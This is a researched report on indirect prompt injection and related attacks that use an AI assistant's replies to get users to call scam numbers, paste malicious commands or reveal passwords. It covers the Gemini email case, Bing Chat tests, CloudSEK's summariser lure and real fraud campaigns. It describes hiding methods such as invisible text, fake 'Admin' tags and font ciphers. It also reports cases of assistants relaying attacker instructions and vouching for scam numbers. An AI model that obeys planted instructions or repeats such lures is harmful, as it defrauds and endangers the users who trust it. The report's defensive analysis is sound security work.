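# Attacks that use an AI assistant's text to make the user act

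## How can an assistant's text cause harm without a tool call?

An AI assistant is a program that runs on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The first popular chatbots took in only what the user typed. Current assistants also read what other people wrote when they summarise emails, answer questions from web pages and go through invoices. Many can also act. To do so, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function (send an email, query a database) and the values to use with it, and ordinary software carries out the request. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built a test assistant with tools to search the web, read the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read and send email, read the address book and store notes.

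The attacks in this report build on indirect prompt injection, which the same paper introduced. An attacker plants instructions in content that an assistant reads, such as an email or web page, and the assistant follows them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. The attacker controls part of the outside source and need not be in contact with the agent when the attack happens.

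*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) formally defines indirect injection in terms of the model's input, a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool results. The model should follow instructions in s and u and treat d only as material. In an indirect injection, an attacker puts text x into d, worded so that the model treats x as an instruction with high authority and produces a response R that breaks the rules in s or departs from what the user wanted in u. Whether a sentence counts as an injection depends on the context. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a request to send the finished report to a certain address. That request is content to summarize if the user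 asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions.

Models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, and Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but not, in practice, solved. Many defenders therefore control what the model can do instead of changing the model. They use a gateway, software between the assistant and the outside world that inspects what passes and can allow, change or block it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) places such checks between a proposed tool call and its execution. A team that rents its model from a provider cannot retrain it or control what strangers write in their emails, but it can refuse a transfer to an unknown account.

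An effect here means a change in the world outside the conversation, such as a payment, an installed program, or a disclosed password. An effect channel is any route by which the assistant's output produces an effect. Tool calls are one such channel, and a user who reads the reply and acts on it is another. Chang and colleagues make a related distinction between injections that change which actions the assistant takes and injections that change only the content of its actions or answer. An invoice that makes the assistant call a payment tool is the first kind, and an invoice that makes it report a total of $50 when the document shows $500 is the second. They add that an attack that changes only content and leaves the user's task properly done evades both checks on actions and checks on whether the assistant finished its job. An accurate email summary with an extra line at the bottom giving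 a phone number to call is an example.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) favour gateway control over tool calls as the most promising foundation for defence, but they list an injected instruction to the user among the harms it does not address.

### Four steps from planted text to harm

A bookkeeper might ask an assistant to summarise an email about an unpaid bill. If an attacker sent the email, it could contain an instruction, invisible on screen, for the assistant to say that the supplier has changed its bank account.

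1. The assistant reads the planted content. Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, where the attacker puts text on a page and waits for a search to retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, as here. Invisibility to the bookkeeper is no obstacle, because the model may receive the underlying text of the email and not the picture on the screen.
2. The assistant relays the instruction. A relayed instruction is an attacker's instruction that the assistant repeats to the user as if it were its own advice. The wording need not be the attacker's. When Greshake and colleagues attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, some of their planted prompts stated only a goal, and the model supplied the persuasion.
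3. The user acts. The bookkeeper opens the bank's website and pays the new account.
4. No later check stops the act. The bank sees a customer who has logged in properly and wants to pay a bill, and lets the payment go.

The third step depends on the user's trust. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, call the pattern agent-mediated deception, a term that also covers agents that do damage without the user's knowledge. They contrast it with phishing, in which a fraudulent message goes straight to the victim. People are somewhat suspicious of unsolicited email, but much less so when an assistant they chose to delegate work to answers a question they asked. According to Li and colleagues, the user stops asking whether something is safe and instead asks whether it is done.

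In the fourth step, protections on the user's machine may not cover what the user does deliberately. The security company Huntress points out in *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* that Gatekeeper, which vets downloaded programs on macOS, does not inspect commands that a user pastes into the Terminal, the window for typed commands.

Harm requires all four steps, so its probability for one planted text and one user is a product:

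P(harm) = P(read) × P(relay | read) × P(act | read, relay) × P(not stopped | read, relay, act)

The bar means "given that". The formula is the chain rule of probability, which does not assume that the steps are independent. In an invented example, the assistant reads the planted text in 30% of cases and relays it in 40% of those, the user acts on 10% of the relayed instructions, and nothing stops 80% of those acts. The product is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0096, or 96 victims per 10,000 emails. Halving any one factor, with the others fixed, halves the number of victims.

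A defender can therefore try to reduce each factor. They can strip invisible text before the model reads the email, train the model to ignore planted instructions or screen its reply for them, warn the user, or have the bank delay payments to new accounts. But reducing one factor may change the others. A filter that catches clumsy lures leaves the convincing ones, which people act on more often. The third factor is then higher among the messages that get through, so total harm falls by a smaller proportion than the share of lures caught.

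Research on prompt injection mostly concerns the early part of the chain. Damianakis and Psounis formalise the attack as a search for the text x that maximises the probability that the response R meets the attacker's objective. If the objective is a reply that contains the false bank details, this probability corresponds to P(relay | read). A success rate measured only on replies leaves out what the bookkeeper and the bank do afterwards.

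### Six acts that attackers ask for

These payloads differ in what they are meant to make the person do. The examples below come from researchers' demonstrations and from real fraud.

- Calling a number. Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, describes an email whose hidden text made Google's Gemini end its summary with a false warning about a stolen password and a telephone number to ring.
- Running a command. In December 2025 Huntress investigated a Mac whose owner had searched for ways to free disk space, opened a ChatGPT conversation among the top results and pasted its command into the Terminal. The command installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The final act is the same as in ClickFix, a fraud that persuades people to paste and run a harmful command themselves, usually as a supposed fix or verification.
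- Installing software. Greshake and colleagues planted a prompt that asked Bing Chat only to convince the user to follow a link. The model presented the link as an urgent security update for the browser.
- Sending money. The bookkeeper's case is the simple form, with the attacker's account in place of the supplier's. Reported losses have come by a less direct path: Android Authority relates that Alex Rivlin, a business owner, rang a number for a cruise line that Google's AI Overviews (the written answers above its search results) had given him. He read out his card details, and unauthorised charges followed.
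- Giving up a password. In another test by Greshake and colleagues, Bing Chat told the user that they had won a free gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. A link in the reply could lead to a false login page.
- Relying on a false "this is safe". The security company LayerX built a web page with a custom font, so that the browser displayed instructions that would hand an attacker control of the computer, while the text available to AI tools was harmless video-game fan fiction. Malwarebytes, in *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026), spells out the consequence: a cautious user asks the assistant whether the command on the page is safe to run, and the assistant says yes.

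The false assurance differs from the others in the list because the assistant doesn't repeat any of the attacker's instruction. The user reads the instruction directly on the page and sensibly asks the assistant about a doubt. The assistant's answer then removes that doubt.

An attack can also involve several acts in sequence. The phone number in a Gemini summary does no damage until the user calls it and the person who answers asks for a password. After that, the attack is ordinary telephone fraud. The list sorts payloads by the act requested in the on-screen text.

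### Three routes into the reply

Attacker text can reach what the user reads in three ways, and only one of them is prompt injection in the strict sense.

The case described so far is a planted instruction. The model should treat an email as material to work with, but it follows part of it as an order. The error is in the assistant, which gives authority to a source that has none.

A planted false fact can cause harm without any such failure. Aurascape, a company that sells AI security products, reported in December 2025 that fraudsters had planted scam telephone numbers on hacked government and university websites, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. The pages paired the numbers with airlines' names in a question-and-answer layout that is easy for a model to quote. When researchers asked an assistant for the official reservations number of Emirates, it gave them the number of a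 scam call centre. Aurascape says this is neither prompt injection nor a jailbreak (an attempt to get past a model's own safety training). Nobody gave the assistant an order; it passed on a number it had found. Gizmodo notes that con artists have put false customer-service numbers into ordinary Google results for years. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in an incident database with a machine-written summary, records repeated cases and reported losses. Neither it nor Rivlin's story establishes how the numbers got into Google's answers.

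The difference between a planted instruction and a planted false fact matters most to whoever builds the filter. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant reports the wrong account number. A detector that looks for instructions in incoming text could catch an email with a hidden order to substitute the number, but not an email that simply stated the wrong number in plain view. The bookkeeper reads the same sentence in both cases. By this test, LayerX's page belongs with the false facts, even though LayerX speaks of prompt injection, because the assistant receives innocent text and describes it correctly.

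An attack that uses a shared conversation doesn't need the user's assistant. ChatGPT and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, let people publish a chat as a web page on the company's own site. In the case that Huntress investigated, the attacker created a conversation full of harmful advice, published it and pushed it up the search rankings. According to IT Brew (2025), the instructions appear to come straight from the AI and not from an outsider. The page is a genuine ChatGPT page in a familiar format, but no model answered the victim's question. In the four-step chain, the victim finds and opens the page instead of the assistant reading and relaying it, and the last two steps are unchanged. A gateway around the victim's own assistant can't stop this attack because that assistant never runs.

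### Where the subject ends

Some attacks do harm through an assistant's output without a tool call but fall outside this subject, because no person decides to do anything harmful. Chang and colleagues describe an assistant that runs in the macOS Terminal and reads a spreadsheet. The user asked only about a customer, but an instruction planted in one cell made the assistant gather data from other rows and write them into its reply as a control sequence, a string of characters that a terminal interprets instead of displaying. The Terminal then sent out a network lookup containing the data. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Damianakis and Psounis cite, also let data leak without anyone clicking. Leaks through a link or an image that the software loads by itself are similar, and the fix for them belongs in the program that displays the reply.

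Without a tool call, the harm has to come from a person's deliberate act, such as dialling a number, pasting text, paying or typing a password. One of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations combines such an act with a tool call. Their planted prompt had the assistant coax users into revealing their real names, with journalists and whistle-blowers as the imagined targets, and then send the name to the attacker inside a search query. Revealing the name is a deliberate act and belongs to this subject, but the search query is a tool call, which a gateway can inspect.

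## What have researchers made assistants tell their users?

Researchers first showed assistants relaying planted instructions to users in 2023, in the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection. They have since done the same with several of Google's Gemini products and with tools that summarise web pages, and they have made assistants present a dangerous page as trustworthy. In nearly all of these tests, the researchers wrote the planted text and played the user who read the reply.

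### Persuasion without a script

Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read whatever page the user had open. They put their instructions in comments in the page's HTML code. Browsers don't display these comments, but the model received them. The page was a local file, so they didn't put the instructions on the public web.

In one session, the tester asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the tester's plans and work. The tester claimed to be a journalist, and the assistant asked whether they wrote under a pen name or their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community, with an access code made from the name's letters. Following the link could have passed the name to whoever ran the site. The planted prompt included an instruction to persuade the user without raising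 suspicion but no topic or technique, both of which the model took from the conversation.

Similarly, the prompt behind the false gift card in the previous section did not say how to convince the user. Bing Chat added time pressure on its own, with a line about an offer "valid only for a limited time". Another prompt led the model to place the attacker's link among its suggestions for further reading. This is less conspicuous than a gift card, and users who have learned to distrust prize offers have no similar reason to distrust a source link. Greshake and colleagues consider it arguably more dangerous because Bing Chat's normal answers also contained links.

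The tests also showed that Microsoft's filtering ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but Bing Chat followed the same sort of text when it came from a web page. The planted instruction usually stayed in force for the whole conversation, so the assistant could ask for the name again after the user had ignored the first request. With another prompt, Bing Chat gave wrong summaries of search results. The paper presents these results as sample sessions and does not count how often a prompt failed.

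### False security alerts in Gemini

*New Google Gemini Vulnerability Enabling Profound Misuse* (12 March 2024), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a test of Gemini Advanced, which could read the user's Google documents. HiddenLayer planted instructions in an otherwise blank document. When the user asked what the document contained, Gemini prompted the user for its password, then replied with a poem about having stolen it. The password never left the conversation, so a real attacker would still have needed a way to get it out.

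Two months later the security company WithSecure tested a way around that problem. Capitella's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* describes an email that made Gemini end its summary of the user's recent mail by announcing that a new version of Gemini was available and that the user could activate it by submitting a code. The code was a secret from another email in the same mailbox, such as a one-time login code, which Gemini had encoded so that the user would not recognise it. Submitting the code gave the secret away.

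Capitella also tried routes that needed little or no persuasion. He tried to make Gemini display an image whose web address contained the secret, because a browser contacts that address automatically, but the session ended with an error. Gemini also would not produce links containing the secret. Google had closed the routes that rely on software to send the data, but a plain sentence still reached the user. Capitella reported the attack on 19 May 2024. Google acknowledged it as an "Abuse Risk" on 30 May and told him the next day that its team knew of the issue and would not fix it for the time being.

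The false password warning appeared in September 2024 in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* (Martin and Yeung, 2024). The researchers emailed their own inbox instructions in white text, which began with the markers a model uses to separate one message from the next, followed by a sentence written to look like a system instruction. If the user asked about a trip to Cancun, Gemini was to warn them that their password was no longer safe and send them to an imitation of a Google address to change it, and it did.

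Martin and Yeung of HiddenLayer then tested other parts of Workspace, Google's office suite. In Slides, they hid instructions in the speaker notes, and Gemini replaced its summary of the presentation with a poem. Slides starts that summary automatically, so the user doesn't have to ask for it. In Drive, a planted document altered the summary of a different document in the same account, and a document shared from another account could also carry the instructions. Google closed the Gmail report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and gave the same reason for Slides. The public record of Google's responses comes from the researchers. SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Shows How Threat Actors Could Abuse Google's Gemini AI Assistant* repeats HiddenLayer's account and includes no statement from Google.

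Figueroa probably had these reports in mind when he wrote, in July 2025, that similar attacks on Gemini had first come to light in 2024, though he does not name any. His post describes a submission to 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward people who find security flaws in generative AI.

In one attack on Gemini in Gmail, the attacker sends an email with harmless visible text and a hidden sentence. The hidden sentence is white and has a font size of zero, so Gmail displays it as blank space. The attacker puts it inside a tag labelled "Admin" and uses it to instruct Gemini, by name, to end its response with a certain warning. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini receives the raw markup, including the hidden sentence and its tag. It writes a summary and adds the attacker's warning word for word, telling the user that their Gmail password is compromised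 and that they should call a telephone number and quote a reference. The email contains no link or attachment for a spam filter to catch.

The "Admin" tag is an imitation that anyone can type into an email. Figueroa says it works because Gemini treats text in such a tag as a higher-priority directive. He may be right, but he gives no comparison with the same email without the tag. Martin and Yeung say the markers in their own email were not essential but often made an injection much stronger.

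0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), the programme's record of the case, dates the disclosure to 4 February 2025 and the publication to 10 July. It rates the severity Medium and credits the finding to "blurrylogic". Much of the press credited Figueroa instead. Kovacs, in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*, writes that Figueroa found the weakness, and Daily Security Review's *Google Gemini Email Summary Flaw Enables Hidden Phishing Attacks* says he both discovered and submitted it. Figueroa's own post does not claim the discovery and attributes the demonstration to a researcher who submitted it to 0DIN.

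Google did not call the behaviour intended this time. It told Kovacs that it had seen no evidence of anyone using this method in attacks, had deployed "numerous strong defenses" and was training its models against such attacks. Google (2025) had described those defences a month before publication. It had trained Gemini 2.5 on adversarial examples, built separate models to detect malicious instructions and added safeguards in the surrounding software. Figueroa knew of published mitigations but wrote that the technique remained viable. He recommended defences including stripping invisible text and scanning summaries for phone numbers.

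### Commands to run

In August 2025 the security company CloudSEK used hidden text to make a summariser deliver a ClickFix lure. Its test page displayed a few paragraphs about nerve signals and the immune system. Invisible sections contained instructions to open the Windows Run dialog, paste an encoded command and press Enter. The command was harmless, but an attacker could replace it with one that installs ransomware.

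The page hid two kinds of text. One was the lure, repeated dozens of times so that it made up most of what the model read, a technique CloudSEK calls "prompt overdose". The other was an order to ignore everything else and output the lure verbatim. Both Sider.ai, a commercial summariser, and a browser extension that CloudSEK had built for the purpose gave the user the steps to run the command.

CloudSEK describes the result as consistent in one place and variable in another. In most runs, the summary contained only the attacker's steps. In others, it mixed them with a condensed version of the visible text, and CloudSEK lists this variability as a limitation of its study. The mixed summary it prints still begins with the full instructions, so mixed summaries may still be harmful. CloudSEK doesn't say how many runs it did or whether the command was ever missing. Its forecast that better wording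 could bring the share of summaries containing only the attacker's steps close to 100% is a guess.

The study concludes that any summariser fed raw HTML is open to the attack, but it names very few products. iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* reports that the test manipulated multiple commercial tools, and CloudSEK mentions testing email clients and web services, but the study describes the output of only one commercial product, Sider.ai. The second success was with CloudSEK's own software, which presumably had none of the defences a vendor might add. CloudSEK also did not test the instruction and the repetition separately, so the test does not show that an "overdose" is necessary.

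LayerX made a web page that shows the user an attacker's commands but hides them from the assistant. It tested the page in December 2025, and the press covered it in March 2026. The page uses a font that works as a substitution cipher, displaying ordinary letters as gibberish and a string of random-looking characters as readable English. The assistant reads fan fiction written in ordinary letters, which the page displays one pixel high and in the background colour. The user sees the random-looking string at normal size, as an English invitation to find a hidden extra from a video game by typing the attacker's commands.

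LayerX asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, whether the page was safe. All of them missed the threat and told the user that the page posed no security concern, and many encouraged the user to follow the steps. Prompts designed to make the assistants notice the trick did not help.

All eleven assistants read a page's HTML without rendering the page. LayerX reports no results for assistants that do render it, so its claim to have compromised "every AI system in the market" is much too broad. An assistant that works from a screenshot would at least have access to the displayed commands. The tested assistants did receive a long block of characters that they could not interpret, and they could have told the user that they couldn't read part of the page.

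The trick works only if the victim types out the displayed commands, because copying them gives the underlying characters, which do nothing when pasted. Malwarebytes advises people to paste the exact command into their assistant rather than rely on its reading of the page. On LayerX's page, that would have produced gibberish, which might have made a careful user stop.

### What the demonstrations leave open

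The demonstrations prove that attackers can reach users through an AI assistant. In every case except CloudSEK's, which used a home-made extension, a product that people could use, with its vendor's settings, showed the user an attacker's message or approved a page that an attacker had written. One success is enough to prove that this is possible, and the successes span several companies and three years.

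The published demonstrations give much less evidence of how often these attacks work than of whether they can work. Martin and Yeung wrote instructions that took effect when the user asked about a trip to Cancun, and then asked about it themselves. The researchers thus made sure the assistant would read the planted text, which sets P(read) to 1 in the four-step chain. They also chose which wording to publish. A screenshot doesn't show whether the first version of an email worked every time or fifty versions were tried before one worked. LayerX comes closest to giving a rate, reporting that all eleven assistants it tested failed, but it tested them on a single page and does not say how many times it asked each one.

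These tests deceived no one, because the researchers knew that the password warning was false and the command was a test. CloudSEK writes that victims are more likely to follow steps that seem to come from a summariser. This assumption is plausible, but CloudSEK's experiment did not test it. In the Gemini case, the only information about victims is Google's statement that it had seen no evidence of the method being used in attacks. That statement is limited to what Google could observe and does not cover any similar attacks by other methods.

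It is also hard to tell whether a given attack still works, because vendors replace models and add filters without announcing which old attacks they have stopped. The closest thing to a retest is the series of reports on Gemini. HiddenLayer and WithSecure made Gemini relay attackers' messages in March, May and September 2024, the 0DIN submission followed in February 2025, and Figueroa still called the technique viable in July. These reports are good evidence that the weakness persisted through several rounds of changes, but they don't measure whether any one attack still works, because each group used a different payload and some used different parts of the product. In its reply to Kovacs, Google mentioned defences in general but did not say that this email had stopped working.

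Google's latest statement, from April, is more cautious. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that indirect injection is not a problem one can solve and move on from. This is consistent with either a high or a low success rate today. A useful retest would send the 2025 email, and variants of it, to the current Gemini many times and count the warnings.

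### Security flaw or bad advice?

LayerX sent its findings to seven companies in mid-December 2025. Six closed the report. Three of them, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, cited social engineering (manipulating people into acting against their own interest), and the other three gave other reasons. The table gives the replies as LayerX quotes or summarises them.

| Company | Decision | Reason given |
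|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report on 17 December and opened a case | (accepted) |
| Google | Accepted it on 17 December with high priority, closed it on 27 January 2026 | The scenario relies too heavily on social engineering |
| Anthropic | Closed it on 16 December | The programme excludes social engineering and problems with the content of prompts and responses |
| Dia (an AI browser) | Closed it on 16 December | Prompt injection counts only if it automatically leaks sensitive data or takes unauthorised actions as the user |
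| OpenAI | Closed it on 17 December | The report lacks the required impact, and the programme excludes such issues |
| Perplexity | Closed it on 17 December | This is a known limitation of language models, and the user has to run the commands by hand |
| xAI | Closed it on 17 December | The programme excludes model issues, which have a separate reporting address |

According to LayerX, only Microsoft fully addressed the issue. LayerX suggests that Google closed its case because a fix would have taken too much effort, but offers no evidence.

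Dia's rule is the most explicit. It treats a problem as a security flaw only if the software leaks data or acts without permission, so it excludes attacks that end in text, no matter how much money the user then loses.

Perplexity gave the fullest argument. It said that no code ran on its servers, that no one gained access to user data or got past a login, and that a user who follows the assistant's suggestion is in the same position as one who follows bad advice on a website. The claims about code, data and logins are correct. The comparison with a website is weaker, because the user in LayerX's scenario already distrusts the website and turns to the assistant for that reason. The comparison works better when an assistant accurately reports what a page visibly recommends, since the reader then knows whose advice it is. It hardly works in the Gemini case, because the recipient never sees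 the attacker's sentence in the email and the warning appears in Google's own interface.

Vendors also have a practical reason to keep their bug bounty rules narrow. Bounties pay for reports that lead to a fix, and engineers can fix a faulty permission check more easily than a model's general tendency to treat what it reads as true. A company that rejects a report may still be working on the problem. Google called the Gmail attack intended behaviour in September 2024, but by June 2025 it was describing several layers of defence against such attacks.

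Google also acted quickly when an attack relied on a feature it could disable. In December 2024 Tenable, another security company, reported that an attacker could plant instructions in a customer's server logs by sending the server a web request containing them. When an administrator had Gemini Cloud Assist summarise the logs, the summary could include a phishing link. Google acknowledged the report the same day and later stopped log summaries from displaying clickable links, though this doesn't prevent a summary from telling the administrator to call a phone number.

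The written rules have changed only slightly. Google's earlier scheme, the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, excluded harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible, and issues that Google already knew about. The second exclusion is relevant because Google told both Capitella and HiddenLayer's researchers that it knew of the weakness. A researcher who retests a known, unfixed attack can expect no reward, which may be one reason retests are scarce.

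In October 2025 Google started a separate programme for AI flaws, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists "phishing enablement" among the issues that qualify. According to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it qualifies only if the attacker injects persistent HTML code into a Google-branded site and the code reaches other users without a warning that the content is user-generated. The programme excludes prompt injections that only affect content. A false plain-text warning, shown once to the person who asked for a summary, would therefore seem to be excluded.

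Organisations other than the vendors give the same kind of attack quite different labels. 0DIN accepted the Gemini email as a vulnerability of medium severity. Figueroa also scores its social impact as moderate, because the attack scales through bulk spam but still needs the user to act. This requirement lowers the score but does not disqualify the report. The OECD's *Google Gemini for Workspace Exposed to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), an entry in its incident monitor, classes HiddenLayer's findings as an AI incident, although Google called the same findings intended behaviour. That label should not count as evidence of victims, because the entry's summary is machine-written and its reasoning rests on proofs of concept and the lack of a fix.

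In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation whose lists of common software weaknesses many security teams use, introduced a list of the main risks of AI agents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). One category, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), comes closer to the subject. Sotiropoulos et al. illustrate it with confident, polished explanations that led human operators to approve harmful actions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it more broadly as the exploitation of people's excessive trust in agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a vendor's guide to the category, includes fraud through an assistant that handles invoices, which is close to the bookkeeper's case.

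The ASI09 category covers attacks that succeed through a person's actions, which most of the bounty rules do not. But when an operator approves an action, the agent usually carries it out, and a gateway can still inspect that tool call. When a user rings a number or types a command, the agent makes no tool call for a gateway to inspect. The launch post names a real incident for six of its ten risks, but none for ASI09.

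Some attacks belong under two of OWASP's headings. The Gemini email starts as ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, where Sotiropoulos and colleagues put hidden-prompt attacks, but it harms the user by exploiting the trust described in ASI09. A team that files it only under ASI01 will look for a fix in the model's input. LayerX's page doesn't instruct the assistant or hijack its goal, so of the two headings, only ASI09 fits.

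## Have criminals used assistants' answers to direct people?

Yes, criminals have steered people to false support lines and harmful commands through assistants' answers and pages on the assistants' own websites. Some of those people lost money or control of their computers. The evidence is much stronger for some routes than for others. Huntress investigated infected Macs whose owners had followed a shared chatbot conversation. Most of the evidence about false telephone numbers comes from victims' own accounts. The attack researchers have demonstrated most often, in which a hidden instruction alters a summary, appears to have no documented victims.

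### False telephone numbers

Aurascape found scam airline numbers in assistants' answers by asking the questions itself. When it asked about booking a British Airways flight, it got the same American number as in the Emirates answer described earlier, this time presented as a "commonly used" reservations line. Gizmodo names Perplexity, an AI search service, as the assistant behind that Emirates answer. Google's AI Overviews gave several false Emirates numbers, with step-by-step instructions for booking. Aurascape says that none of the numbers belonged to the airlines.

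On the hacked websites and in the YouTube and Yelp posts, the fraudsters used the exact words of likely questions, such as an airline's name followed by "customer support number", and repeated the name and phone number several times. According to Aurascape, ordinary manipulation of search results aims for a high place in a list, whereas these fraudsters want to be the single source that the assistant quotes. A user who gets only one answer also doesn't see a second result with a different number.

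Aurascape saw the planted pages and the wrong answers, and inferred that the pages caused the answers. That inference is reasonable, since the numbers in the answers matched those on the pages and the assistants often cited such pages. In several other tests, an assistant gave the right number while drawing on pages that contained scam numbers. Qi Deng, Aurascape's lead researcher, concluded that more of the false numbers would reach users in time. This conclusion is weaker, because the same observation could mean that assistants often pick the right number even when some of their sources are contaminated. Aurascape's announcement does not include the number of questions asked, so readers cannot estimate the failure rate from it.

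Aurascape believes it found the first real campaign of this kind, but ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) described almost the same method in July. ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company, had found PDFs with false customer-service numbers on government and university sites, including one at the University of Texas. Posts on the book-review site Goodreads repeated the content. A Google AI answer then presented one of the numbers as genuine, and ZeroFox reports the same result with other numbers and brands.

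CYJAX, another threat intelligence company, counted more than 154 web addresses posing as support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa, all on a free hosting service run by Cloudflare. This is evidence that fraudsters plant false support numbers on a large scale, but not that any assistant repeated them. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud*, about scams on users of payment apps, identifies one AI-generated summary that recommended a false support number. Some of the numbers fraudsters publish therefore reach assistants' answers, but the share is unknown.

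The companies have said little publicly. Android Authority says Google is reportedly aware of the false numbers. When Gizmodo asked Perplexity the Emirates question after Aurascape's report, the assistant declined to give a number, warned that many of the numbers online belonged to third-party agencies, and referred the reporter to the airline's website. The answer was sensible, but it isn't a company statement, and it doesn't show whether Perplexity had changed anything, because Gizmodo had not asked the question before.

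The best-known individual loss is that of Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas real estate broker who wanted to book a shuttle for a European cruise, as Jacobs relates in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*. The man who answered the phone knew the exact pickup location and quoted accurate prices, according to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, and Rivlin found the fraudulent charges the next morning. The assistant only supplied the number, and the man on the phone did the rest of the persuading with details that a genuine agent would also have known.

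The story comes from Rivlin's Facebook post. Frank on Fraud presents him as an early victim of the practice that Aurascape described, but he was calling about a cruise, and nothing in his account connects the number to the airline campaign. Retellings disagree on whether he lost money. Particle.news' *Google's AI Search Surfaced Scam Support Numbers, Prompting Company Action*, a digest of other outlets' reports, reports that he nearly lost money before he noticed the charges.

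The largest reported loss is even less certain. Particle.news mentions a customer of Swiggy, an Indian delivery company, who lost more than $3,400 after calling a number that Google had displayed. JikGuard's *Scammers have infiltrated Google's AI responses* describes a Swiggy customer who became suspicious and ended the call when the supposed agent asked him to share his screen. These may be two people, or one person whose story changed as outlets repeated it. The $3,400 loss should not count as established until someone traces it to a named victim or a police report.

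Swiggy offers customer support only by chat, so any telephone number given for it is false. An assistant that searches for one can find only numbers that fraudsters have published. The correct answer, that no number exists, appears on few web pages.

### A false confirmation from Meta AI

Facebook users are in the same position because Meta gives them no telephone support. In 2024 this cost Dave Gaudreau, a former provincial politician in Manitoba, $500, which PayPal later refunded. heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* retells his story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Gaudreau needed help moving his Facebook app to a new phone. He found a support number through a web search but suspected a scam, so he asked Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger.

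Gaudreau asked Meta AI whether the number was a Facebook help line, a question Willison (2024) quotes in *31st May 2024*. Meta AI replied that it was, and that Meta listed it as a support contact. He called, and the man who answered persuaded him to install another app. The fraudsters then used his PayPal account to buy an Apple gift card and tried to buy Bitcoin with his credit card. The last step of the four-step chain partly failed because his bank blocked the Bitcoin purchase and his wife grew suspicious while he was still on the phone.

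More people checked this case than any of the other telephone frauds. Gaudreau kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. CBC called the number and reached someone posing as Facebook support. The Winnipeg police told CBC that they had an active investigation and had passed it to their financial crimes unit (University of Manitoba, *Winnipeg man caught in scam*, 2024). Meta told CBC that it could not verify the false information and that Meta AI sometimes gives incorrect answers.

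Willison calls the reply a total hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. This is the most likely explanation, though Meta AI could also have drawn on a scam page that listed the number. Either way, the fraudster only had to put a number where people would find it, without tampering with the model or planting anything for it to read. Gaudreau gave the number to the assistant himself.

Gaudreau tried to follow the usual safety advice to check a suspicious number with the company. He assumed the chatbot inside Facebook's own app represented the company, and told CBC that he therefore had no reason to doubt it. As with LayerX's web page, the assistant did harm by removing a doubt that had been protecting the user.

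### Shared conversations

The strongest evidence of harm comes from computer infections. On 5 December 2025 Huntress examined an alert about Atomic macOS Stealer, or AMOS, the password-stealing program in the disk-space case. Its analysts expected a phishing email or a fake installer, but they traced the infection back through the pasted command and the ChatGPT conversation to a Google search for "Clear disk space on macOS". Their findings document this one person's case from the first search to the theft of data.

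The conversation included an assurance that the steps would not touch personal data. Once the command ran, a script displayed a prompt for the "System Password" that did not look like Apple's, checked the password the victim typed, and used it to take full control of the machine. AMOS also looks for two applications that manage cryptocurrency wallets and replaces them with imitations that prompt the owner to re-enter the secret phrase that unlocks the funds. Huntress does not report whether this victim lost money, or how much.

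Huntress repeated the search in several wordings and found poisoned results each time. One was a conversation on Grok's website with the same instructions and a slightly different download address. Huntress concludes that the campaign was deliberate and widespread. The matching texts on two platforms are good evidence that it was deliberate. It is fair to call it widespread in terms of the searches affected, but one infected computer is not enough to estimate the number of victims.

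Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found a similar campaign aimed at people who wanted Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes paid Google ads that led to a shared conversation on ChatGPT's website, which looked like an installation guide. The attackers had prompted ChatGPT to write the guide, then removed the earlier exchanges that would have given them away. The command in the guide installed AMOS and a backdoor, a hidden program that lets the attacker return.

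Kaspersky saw the advertisement, the page and the malware, but reports no individual victim. ChatGPT's name made the guide credible, but Kaspersky points out two chances to notice the fraud. A line above the conversation identified it as a copy of an exchange between ChatGPT and an anonymous user, and ChatGPT would usually have warned a reader who pasted the command into a new chat.

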